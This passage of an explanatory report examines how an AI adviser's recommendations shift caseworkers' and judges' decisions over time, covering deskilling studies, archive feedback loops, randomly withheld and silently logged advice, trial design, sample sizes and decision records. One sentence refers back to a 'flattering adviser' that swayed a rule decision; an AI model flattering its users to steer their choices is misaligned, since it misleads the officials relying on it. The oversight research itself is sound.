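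| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error on the change from "before" to "after" includes a fall of about five points. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

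Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both papers, told Scientific American (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026) that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The Polish situation is more relevant to the licensing agency, whose caseworkers will keep using the adviser for most files.

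Randomised trials have shown that people can perform worse on their own after only a few minutes of AI help. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,060. Some solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with a chatbot available, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone in each trial the same three final problems.

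| Trial | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the original fraction trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers instead screened everyone with an unaided pretest, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

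The results may reflect missed practice more than lost skill. The people without AI had just worked through up to a dozen problems alone, while 61% of the AI users in the trial with a pretest said they had mainly asked for answers. Those users got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may not be causal, although the two groups had similar pretest scores. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

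Missed practice would matter most for the agency's recruits, who learn the job while using the adviser. Scientific American describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others. The same article reports a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

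*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated use have mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, and have not examined whether they can still reason independently. Measuring reliance alone would miss a caseworker who follows advice only when it is good but can no longer decide a file alone.

To check for skill loss, the agency could have caseworkers decide a few archived files each year without advice, using files where the rules determine the answer. Caseworkers who had lost skill would make more mistakes, probably toward both approval and refusal, and the increase would be largest among heavy users of the adviser. If the unaided decisions instead moved consistently toward refusal, caseworkers would more likely have absorbed the adviser's standard.

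### Past decisions as precedents and training data

An agency's past decisions can influence new ones. Caseworkers consult old files to keep their decisions consistent, the adviser's search may retrieve similar cases, and a vendor may train the next version on the archive. If the agency keeps decisions for five years, then after four years of using the adviser, four fifths of its archive will date from that period. The material the adviser draws on will have changed even if its code has not.

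A simple model shows when this feedback matters. Suppose applicants with old fines make up 10% of the total, and caseworkers would refuse 20% of them without the adviser. Each year the adviser recommends refusing them at last year's actual rate plus a constant push b of ten percentage points. Caseworkers settle between their own standard s and the adviser's, with a constant weight w of 0.5 on the adviser's. The refusal rate for this group is then

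r(t) = (1 − w) × s(t) + w × [r(t−1) + b]

The result depends on whether the caseworkers' own standard stays at 20% or follows last year's decisions.

| Year | Refusal rate if caseworkers keep their standard | Refusal rate if they follow precedent | Added to the agency's overall rate if they follow precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 27.5% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 28.8% | 35% | 1.5 |
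| 4 | 29.4% | 40% | 2.0 |

If caseworkers keep their own standard, the rise in the group's refusal rate slows and never passes 30%. If they treat last year's decisions as the norm, the group's rate in the model rises by five points every year until the adviser recommends refusing everyone in the group. The agency's overall refusal rate follows the same path as before, from 20% to 22%, although neither the adviser's push nor the weight caseworkers give it has grown. The Lock-in Hypothesis describes a similar loop for people's beliefs.

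Real agencies have some limits on drift that the model leaves out. Courts overturn decisions, legislatures rewrite rules, and a careful vendor may train only on checked files. But outcomes provide one-sided correction, because the agency never sees how refused applicants would have behaved. The archive available to train a new version would therefore contain evidence against some grants and almost none against refusals.

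Standard trials are likely to miss this mechanism, because a caseworker who reads a colleague's old file is indirectly exposed to any AI advice the colleague received. Wang and Baiocchi assume no such indirect exposure in their design.

The agency could look for the loop by running the same test files through the adviser twice, once with a search limited to decisions made before the adviser was introduced and once with the full archive. More refusals with the full archive would show that the later decisions are feeding back into the advice. To check for the same effect through training data, the agency could train two versions of the adviser, one with the later decisions and one without. The human half of the loop needs a separate test, in which randomly chosen caseworkers decide the same files using either old or recent precedents.

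### Many offices with the same adviser

An adviser can cause national drift as more agencies adopt it, even if its effect on each agency is constant. Suppose the licensing agency is one of four equally large regional agencies, and a different one adopts the same adviser each year. Each agency's refusal rate rises by two points as soon as it adopts the adviser and then stays level, so no single agency drifts. But the national refusal rate rises by 0.5 points each year, for a total of 2 points by the fourth year.

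Agencies that share an adviser also lose a useful warning sign. An agency that refuses 22% while its neighbours refuse 20% has a reason to investigate, but if all four have moved to 22%, each looks normal beside the others. Staff who move between the agencies, or copy each other's guidance, may spread the new standard to people who rarely use the adviser.

When several agencies use the same adviser, the effect on an applicant can be large even if the average refusal rate doesn't change. Suppose three agencies each have a 50% chance of refusing a borderline application. If they decide independently, the applicant has a 12.5% chance of refusal by all three. If all three always follow the same adviser, that chance is 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues list "homogenized decision patterns" among the societal risks of overreliance, but they didn't measure them.

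Offices can converge without any drift in the overall rate. For example, two offices that refused 15% and 25% of cases could both move to 20%. A new national rulebook or a shared training course could also make offices more alike. To confirm that the adviser is responsible, several offices would have to decide the same test files before and after adopting it. If the adviser is responsible, their decisions should become more similar and move toward its recommendations, and offices with a different adviser or none should change less.

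### How long the studies last

The longest of these AI studies cover about three years, and most are far shorter. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, but doctors joined and finished at different times. For the experienced doctors, the average examination after the AI was removed came less than ten months after the average examination before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline, but they warn that doctors may improve or get worse over such a long period for reasons unrelated to AI. The American survey lasted ten months, the credit-rating studies had three sessions each, and the trials by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes. The accountants had more than ten years of exposure, but to software without AI.

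None of these studies follows officials who use one AI adviser for four years alongside a comparable group who never had it, so it is unknown whether an early effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses. If an agency measured an effect of 0.5 points in year one and 1.0 in year two, the effect could reach 2.0 points by year four if it kept growing at the same pace. If each further increase were half the previous one, it would reach about 1.4 points. The two outcomes differ by 125 refusals a year, and the first two years' figures are consistent with both.

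Isolating the effect of long use would be difficult even in a four-year study, because vendors update their products and staff leave. If a fifth of the agency's caseworkers left each year, only about 16 of the original 40 would remain after four years, and many of their colleagues would have learned the job with the adviser already in use.

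## Measuring the counterfactual by withholding advice

An agency can learn how its adviser affects decisions by running an experiment on its own files, without relying on published studies. Suppose a caseworker refused a licence to the applicant with the old fine after reading the adviser's recommendation. Nobody can find out whether the same caseworker would have granted it without the advice, because the caseworker has already seen the recommendation and a colleague who decides the file afresh has different habits.

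Let dᵢ(1) be the decision on file i if the caseworker sees the advice and dᵢ(0) the decision if the caseworker doesn't. A refusal is coded as 1 and a grant as 0. The adviser's effect on that file is dᵢ(1) − dᵢ(0), but the agency observes only one of the two terms.

It can still measure the average effect by withholding advice at random. Suppose that in year four the agency's software tosses a coin for each of the 20,000 applications and shows the advice only on heads. The files without advice then show roughly what would have happened to the others:

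average effect = refusal rate with advice shown − refusal rate with advice withheld

If caseworkers refuse 2,200 of 10,000 files with advice and 2,100 of 10,000 without it, the estimated effect of the advice is one percentage point, or about 100 extra refusals. The experiment can't show which people were refused because of the advice.

The software has to randomly assign each file to be handled with or without advice before anyone reads it, or caseworkers could steer difficult applications toward the advice. The analysis also has to keep every file in its assigned group, even if a caseworker got the advice some other way. Moving such files to the other group would bring back the differences between keen and reluctant users that random assignment removed.

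### Recording advice that nobody sees

The adviser should still run on the withheld files, with the software storing its recommendation instead of showing it. Wang and Baiocchi note that with this method, called silent deployment, the recommendation is known for every case, whether or not the decision-maker saw it. The agency can then measure how often caseworkers reach the adviser's conclusion without having seen it, which it can't learn from a high agreement rate alone.

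*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes a related method, the silent trial, which hospitals use to test medical AI in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Hospitals mostly use these trials to check a tool before launch. A silent month before adoption would also have given the licensing agency a record of how the adviser's recommendations leaned relative to decisions that no AI advice had influenced.

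*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a live trial that withheld AI advice from some clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for errors and issued green, yellow or red alerts. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but did not have to change their decision. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the rest, it ran in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without displaying them. The final groups of 57 and 49 clinicians handled 39,579 visits in total (the abstract gives 39,849).

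Comparison with the hidden alerts showed that the visible ones changed very little in the first month. Visits ended with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often when clinicians could see the alerts than when they couldn't. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and telling each one how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked among their colleagues'. The rate then fell substantially among clinicians with the tool. Penda had checked the alerts and thought most of them were good, but an agency that coached its staff in this way would also strengthen the effect of any lean in its adviser.

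During the trial, the share of visits in which the advised clinicians' first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning from the tool. That is plausible, but the clinicians were also receiving coaching over the same period, and they may partly have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Randomly removing the tool from some of them would have better tested what they could do without it.

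### Withheld risk scores in a Wisconsin court

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly withheld advice from its judges for two and a half years. The judges decide whether an arrested person can go home before trial on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

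*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way of randomising. A clerk gave each case the next number in sequence. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, court staff calculated the PSA but didn't give it to the judge. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which were coming. The first analysis covered the first 12 months and included 1,891 people, each counted once.

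Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but the hidden recommendations show more than that average does. The counts in the table come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses a slightly updated version of the same data.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
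|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge agreed with 75.5% of the recommendations when they were shown and 69.9% when they were withheld, so most of the agreement did not depend on the advice. Showing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing a recommendation never made the judge decide against it, the advice changed the decision in nearly a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the recommendation (5.6 / 30.1). Silent deployment therefore lets us estimate the switch fraction without asking anyone for a first judgment.

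The judge became harsher where the PSA recommended cash bail and more lenient where it didn't, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out.

The finding of "little overall effect" also does not rule out a drift as large as the licensing agency's, which was two points. The overall difference in cash bail was 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to +4.3 points.

The complete data showed a clearer effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet the researchers found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness, so an evaluation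 limited to these outcomes would have missed the change in decisions. They suspect that the scores predicted behaviour poorly, and estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

### Did advice on one case affect the next?

A judge who sees the PSA in one case may remember it in the next, where the printout is missing. The comparison would then understate the PSA's influence, because some of that influence would reach the cases without advice. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over using the judge's 274 hearing dates. They checked whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a PSA on the previous hearing date, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.71).

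In their simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting carry-over only if the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.7 times as high after a day when every case had a PSA as after a day when none did. The court usually imposes cash bail in about 25% of cases, and an effect that large would raise the rate to 48%.

The trial was also a poor test for slow change. Since about half of all cases came with a PSA throughout, the judge's long-run exposure hardly varied. Comparing one hearing date with the next can detect a short-lived reaction, but not what two years of PSA printouts did to the judge's general standard. Counting each arrested person only once doesn't solve this, because the judge still saw many cases.

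The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 the court would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. Once the trial ended, nobody could compare cases with and without advice to check whether the PSA's influence was growing. An agency that wants to detect drift would have to keep withholding advice from a small share of files after deciding to adopt the adviser.

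### Why withholding advice can miss half the drift

The licensing agency's one-point gap in year four leaves out the skilling effect, because years of advice have already changed how its caseworkers decide when advice is withheld. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas give the size of the omitted effect.

Let r(a, b) be the refusal rate in year four. Here a is 1 for caseworkers who have always had advice and 0 for those who have never had it, and b is 1 if they see advice on the current file and 0 if they don't. The table applies the formulas to the refusal rates from the earlier example.

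| Effect | Formula | At the agency, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | r(1, 1) − r(0, 0) | 22 − 20 = 2 |
| Immediate, δ | r(0, 1) − r(0, 0) | 20.5 − 20 = 0.5 |
| Habituation, Δ | r(1, 1) − r(0, 1) | 22 − 20.5 = 1.5 |
| Skilling, λ | r(1, 0) − r(0, 0) | 21 − 20 = 1 |

Wang and Baiocchi apply these formulas to outcomes, but the same subtraction works on decisions, which are what we need to measure to detect drift.

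Withholding advice from randomly chosen files measures r(1, 1) − r(1, 0), which equals τ − λ, or one point of the two-point drift in this example. If caseworkers had fully absorbed the adviser's standard, they would refuse 22% of files with or without advice. The experiment would then show no effect, and managers might conclude that the adviser was harmless. If years of advice had instead made caseworkers more lenient when working alone, so that they refused only 19% of the withheld files, the gap would be three points and would overstate the drift.

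Withholding advice from the day of adoption only partly solves the problem, because withholding also slows habituation. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model of growing automation bias, people follow advice more readily the larger the share of their past cases that came with it. If we apply this model to the agency's decisions and ignore the skilling effect, an agency that always withheld half its advice would eventually measure 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.25 points, instead of two. If it withheld only 5%, it would measure about 1.9 points. Withholding a smaller share changes the staff less but yields fewer files to compare.

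The four effects can also help to explain why an adviser's influence has grown. Wang and Baiocchi split the change since the start into two parts:

τ(t) − τ(1) = [δ(t) − δ(1)] + Δ(t)

The bracket is the change in how strongly advice affects someone who has never seen it before. It may grow because the mix of applicants has changed or because the vendor has updated the adviser, though the adviser doesn't change in the fixed-algorithm trials that Wang and Baiocchi consider. If the agency's immediate effect was 0.5 points in year one and is still 0.5 in year four, the whole increase of 1.5 points comes from habituation, and retraining staff might reduce it. If the immediate effect has risen to two points, retraining experienced staff would probably do little, and the agency should look at the software and the applications instead.

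### Late starts and early stops

To estimate all four rates in the same year, the agency would need caseworkers with different histories of advice. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) shows how to stagger the start of a treatment whose effect changes with repetition, such as a promotional mailing that people gradually learn to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that stop early, always receive advice or never receive it. They call the result a stepped double wedge, after the two staircases that the starts and stops form on a chart.

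They also derive a formula for dividing people among the groups to limit the worst-case error. If each year counts as one period and the results are rounded to whole people, the formula divides the agency's 40 caseworkers as follows:

| Group | Caseworkers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advised | 6 | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never advised | 7 | – | – | – | – |
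| Start in year 2 | 5 | – | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Start in year 3 | 5 | – | – | Advice | Advice |
| Start in year 4 | 6 | – | – | – | Advice |
| Stop after year 1 | 3 | Advice | – | – | – |
| Stop after year 2 | 4 | Advice | Advice | – | – |
| Stop after year 3 | 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | – |

In year four, the 22% rate is estimated from the always-advised group and the 20% rate from the never-advised group. The 20.5% rate comes from the six people who have just started receiving advice, and the 21% rate from the four who have just stopped. A recession or a new law would affect all the groups, so it couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the adviser. Earlier in the trial, groups whose access to advice has been the same so far can be pooled. For example, someone due to stop after year three counts as always advised until then.

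Year-long periods are too long, however. Caseworkers who start in January will have seen hundreds of recommendations by December, so only their first weeks show the immediate effect. Shorter periods would solve this, but they need more groups and therefore more people.

The design also carries over the assumptions that the algorithm stays fixed and that caseworkers don't influence one another. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge two further problems with large language models, which produce long texts instead of a single recommendation and may adapt to each user. To deal with influence between colleagues, they suggest randomising whole offices, but the licensing agency can't do this because it has only one.

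Few researchers have tried anything similar. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only two staggered the start dates of whole groups of decision-makers. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. The median number of decisions per person was 28, about three weeks' work for a caseworker at the licensing agency. The review's count of 51 trials on repeated exposure is approximate, because an AI tool first classified the trials and Wang corrected 36 of its entries on this question by hand.

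### How many files an experiment needs

For two equal groups with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of files needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Because the difference is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many files.

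| Refusal rates compared | Gap, in points | Files per group | Time at 20,000 files a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 22% | 2 | 6,500 | 8 months |
| 21% and 22% | 1 | 26,500 | 2 years 8 months |
| 20% and 20.5% | 0.5 | 101,000 | 10 years |

The first row compares long-time users with people who never had the adviser. Randomly withholding advice on individual files can't create a group who never had it, so the agency can't make this comparison that way, even though the row looks manageable. The second row shows the comparison the agency can make with its present staff. The third row shows the effect of advice on people who have never seen it before, which the agency could not detect soon enough to be useful.

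Withholding advice from fewer files makes the test even slower. If the agency withholds it from 5% of files, or 1,000 a year, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point gap.

Silent deployment partly solves this problem because the agency knows what the adviser recommended on every file, shown or hidden. Suppose, as in the earlier model of growing trust, that the adviser recommends refusing the 20% of files that caseworkers would refuse anyway, plus another 5%, and that its advice changes nothing on the remaining 75%. The agency can leave out that 75%, which only adds noise. Among the files with a recommendation to refuse, an overall rise in refusals from 20% to 22% becomes a rise from 80% to 88%. Detecting that rise takes about 330 such files per group, so the agency needs about 1,300 ordinary files per group instead of 6,500.

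It still has to withhold advice from files of every kind. If the screen went blank only when the adviser recommended refusal, caseworkers would soon learn that a blank screen meant "refuse". The real saving would also be smaller than in this example, because summaries and draft letters can influence decisions on files where the adviser recommends a grant.

### Why 40 caseworkers are too few

Giving the adviser to 20 randomly chosen caseworkers and withholding it from the other 20 would create a never-advised group. Each caseworker decides 500 files a year, so each group would decide 10,000. That may not be enough to detect a two-point difference, because the estimate of 6,500 files per group assumes that files are independent, and files decided by the same person aren't. A strict caseworker is strict on all 500, and with only 20 people in each group, chance can easily put more strict caseworkers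 in one than in the other.

Suppose the caseworkers' own refusal rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

√[2 × (0.05² + 0.16/500) / 20] = 0.017, or 1.7 points

Here 0.05² is the variation between people, and 0.16/500 is the chance variation in one person's 500 files. The 10,000 files in each group carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. The experiment would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting a two-point effect, and an 80% chance only if the effect were nearly five points. More files per person would hardly help, because the variation between people is much larger than the chance variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, the agency would need about 110 caseworkers in each group.

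The agency could detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for each caseworker's refusal rate from before the adviser was introduced. If past strictness has a correlation of 0.8 with present strictness, the smallest effect the agency could reliably detect falls from nearly five points to about three, which is still larger than the drift.

Penda's trial could randomise clinicians because it included 106 of them and was designed to detect larger effects. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found treatment errors in about seven fewer visits per 100 when clinicians had the tool.

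The double wedge needs even more people, since it spreads them over more groups. At the agency, the year-four estimate of the global effect would compare six caseworkers with seven, with a standard error of about three points. On the same assumptions about how much caseworkers vary, detecting a two-point effect would take nearly 700 of them in total. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, when habituation raised agreement with the advice by 20 points, a trial needed about 175 decision-makers before the double wedge estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising single decisions did. When habituation raised agreement by only five points, the trial needed about 3,700.

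The licensing agency therefore can't measure its whole drift alone. It can withhold advice on randomly chosen files to learn how much the advice affects its current staff's decisions. A national ministry with dozens of licensing offices could randomise when each office adopts the adviser and keep a few offices without it for several years.

### Is it fair to withhold advice at random?

If the agency withholds advice at random, two people with identical applications could receive different decisions. If the advice is good, the one whose caseworker didn't see it has a legitimate complaint. But chance already has a larger effect when the agency assigns files to caseworkers. An applicant assigned a caseworker one standard deviation stricter than average faces a refusal rate five points higher, compared with the one-point difference from seeing the advice. Withholding advice at random could still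 harm applicants, but only that would let the agency measure whether its advice leads to people being treated well.

The complaint is stronger when advice is withheld years after adoption than when it is withheld at the start. The ethics committee for the Penda trial required no consent beyond the clinics' general form, partly because patients of the clinicians without the tool received the care they would have had anyway during a phased introduction. The same reasoning would apply to the licensing agency at adoption. That reasoning is weaker in year four, when withholding advice means taking a tool away from caseworkers who may have lost some ability to work without it.

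The agency could protect applicants by revealing the hidden advice after the caseworker has recorded a decision but before the letter goes out. The experiment would use the first decision, and the caseworker could still correct a clear mistake, such as overlooking the rule on old fines. However, caseworkers who know they will get a second look may take less care over the first decision.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The adviser produces its recommendation whether or not it is withheld, and storing it is cheap. If each withheld file took 15 minutes longer, withholding advice from 1,000 files a year would add 250 hours of work, or about six weeks for one full-time employee.

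### Staff who use another chatbot

A caseworker who gets no advice on a file may paste it into a public chatbot. If this happened on 30% of the withheld files and the chatbot had the same influence as the adviser, the one-point gap would shrink to 0.7 points, and the agency would need about twice as many files to detect it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI, and METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Caseworkers usually can't opt out of an agency's trial, but the most enthusiastic AI users are the most likely to find another tool when the agency withholds its own.

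Public chatbots belong in the counterfactual if caseworkers would have used them had the agency never bought its adviser. Leaving them available measures what the adviser adds, which an agency needs to know when choosing between vendors. Blocking them would give a cleaner comparison, but it would measure the effect of having any AI advice at all. That figure is the relevant one for a legislature worried about AI influence in general. In either case, the agency should log the use of other tools so that it knows which effect it has measured.

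### Decisions too rare to randomise

A ministry that draws up one budget a year produces only four in four years. Suppose it used an AI adviser in two of those years, chosen at random, and spent less on housing in both than in either of the other two. There are six ways to choose two years out of four, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in six. Even this result, the clearest that four budgets could give, would be weak evidence. The ministers, the economy and probably the ministry's software would also have changed over that time.

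Splitting the budget into parts helps only a little. The ministry could show its analysts AI advice on a random half of 200 spending lines, but the lines share one total, so money cut from a line because of the advice may move to a line without advice. It could instead ask separate teams of officials to prepare mock budgets from the same papers, some with the AI adviser and some without. That would show how the advice affects officials in an exercise, but it would leave out the bargaining between ministers that shapes a real budget.

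Randomisation is equally impractical for a single decision about the agency's rules, such as the one the flattering adviser influenced in the earlier example. For such decisions, an institution has to rely instead on its records and on non-randomised comparisons.

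## What decision records can and cannot show

An institution that can't withhold advice at random has to look for the AI adviser's influence in its decision records. A decision record is what the institution stores about a single decision. A traditional case file holds the application, the reasons and the result. That is usually enough to defend the decision on appeal, but working out whether an AI adviser influenced it takes more information.

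| Item in the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Did the advice change because the vendor changed the product? |
| The caseworker's prompt | Did the question favour one answer? |
| Documents the search retrieved and omitted | Which rules and facts did the model never receive? |
| Advice and options shown on the screen | What could the caseworker have seen and chosen? |
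| The caseworker's judgment before seeing the advice | Did the decision change afterwards? |
| Edits to the adviser's draft | Which words are the caseworker's own? |
| Time taken | Was there time to read the file? |
| Reasons | How does the caseworker justify the decision? |
| Result and any appeal | What happened to the applicant, and did anyone overturn it? |

Omitted documents are easy to overlook. A search tool ranks passages and gives the model only the first few. If the licensing agency stores the whole ranking, an auditor can see that the instruction to disregard old fines came seventh and that the model received only five passages. Otherwise the auditor sees an answer with accurate citations and no sign that anything was left out. Niu argues that oversight should rely on what an organisation can log, including the evidence the system omitted, the options on the screen and what happens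 when users dissent.

The British government's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", but AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed. A manager who receives an edited letter can't do that unless someone kept the AI's original draft.

### Warning signs and innocent explanations

The agency could calculate five measures from these records. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that staff formally reject. These two rates may not add up to 100%. For example, if the system recommends refusing an application and the caseworker instead writes to the applicant about a blank answer, the caseworker has neither followed the recommendation nor formally rejected it. Edit distance is the number of words a caseworker adds, deletes or replaces in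 a draft, divided by the draft's length. The other two measures are the time per case and the number of options the caseworker considered.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Agreement rises from 85% to 95% | The vendor fixed errors that caseworkers used to correct |
| Overrides fall by half | Applications became simpler, so fewer recommendations were doubtful |
| Time per case falls by a third | Caseworkers find the relevant rules faster |
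| Edit distance falls from 20% to 5% | The vendor taught the adviser the agency's house style |
| Caseworkers consider two options instead of three | A new law abolished conditional licences |

Edit distance can also give false reassurance, because it measures how many words a caseworker changes in the adviser's draft, not how much those changes matter. In a 400-word refusal letter, replacing "failed to disclose" with "did not mention" changes three words, or under 1%, but makes the applicant look careless instead of dishonest. Rewriting the standard paragraph on how to appeal might change 80 words, or 20%, and leave the decision as the adviser drafted it.

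Extreme values are harder to explain away. A caseworker who signs 90 seconds after opening a 60-page file can't have read it in that time, but may have read it on paper the day before. Even here, a reviewer needs to talk to the caseworker before drawing a conclusion.

### One file with a first judgment

Suppose a caseworker at the licensing agency reviews the applicant with the six-year-old fine, the good reference and the blank answer. The adviser recommends refusal, and the caseworker refuses. An ordinary record shows only that they agreed. Before seeing the recommendation, the caseworker may have already intended to refuse, or may have been about to grant the licence.

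Now suppose the caseworker had been required to enter a judgment before seeing the advice, and had written "write to the applicant about the blank, then probably grant". The record would then show that the decision changed after the advice appeared. The search log suggests why, since the model never received the instruction to disregard old fines. That still isn't proof, because the caseworker may have gone back to the form and noticed that the blank question was the one about convictions. If the adviser drafted the written reasons, they can't establish which explanation is right.

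First judgments are more informative over many files. Suppose that in year four the agency collects them on 2,000 randomly chosen files. Caseworkers initially want to refuse 420 of these applicants, or 21%, and end up refusing 440, or 22%. They switch to refusal in 35 cases and to a grant in 15, for a net rise of 20 refusals. The standard error of the net change is about √(35 + 15), or seven files, so the agency would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Randomly withholding advice would require more than 50,000 files to give the same chance. Collecting first judgments requires fewer files because it allows the agency to compare each caseworker's first judgment with their final decision on the same file.

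This makes the inference less secure, because staff can change a decision on a second look without any advice. To check for this, the agency could ask staff to judge a random half of the sampled files twice before the advice appears. If the second judgments also moved toward refusal, rereading would explain part of the change. First judgments also don't show how much staff have already learned from the adviser. Without the adviser, the agency would have refused 20%, so half of the two-point drift is already present in the 21% refused at first judgment.

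If entering a judgment takes three minutes, 2,000 files take 100 hours a year. Caseworkers who normally start with the AI summary would also have to read each file to form a view without it. At half an hour per file, that would add another 1,000 hours, about six months' work for one employee, and use up some of the time the agency bought the adviser to save.

### Estimating AI use from published text

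Outsiders rarely see records like these, so some researchers look for traces of AI in the texts that institutions publish. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a collection of texts as a mixture of human and machine writing and estimates the proportions that best fit it. In 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, the estimated AI share rose from 3.1% of sentences in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

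Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of human and AI text whose proportions they knew. For UN press releases it overestimated the machine-written share by 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, so a reading of 13.7% corresponds to a true share of about 10.6%. The method can also underestimate the share, because it misses AI text that people have edited heavily. The estimated share grew more slowly after 2023, and the researchers can't tell whether adoption levelled off or text from newer models became harder to detect.

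Suvanto and colleagues studied the British and Swedish parliaments using a classifier that classifies individual texts. It adds up weights for words and pairs of words, which are positive for those more common in machine writing. Language models wrote half of its training texts from summaries of real ones. The classifier correctly classified 95% of British test paragraphs and 97% of Swedish ones. The headline rate of 15.5% for British statements in early 2026 counts any statement with at least one flagged paragraph. When the classifier was applied to each statement as a whole, it flagged only 2.1%.

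In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, on 3,068 government documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Most documents scored low. All ten sources were near zero in 2021, and four showed significant signs of AI writing by April 2026. One of the strongest signals came from China's internet regulator, where the detector flagged an average of 13% of each document. The White House science office showed no signal, but its 2026 sample contained only five documents. Pangram partly funded the study, and there is little independent evidence of how well the detector works in Chinese.

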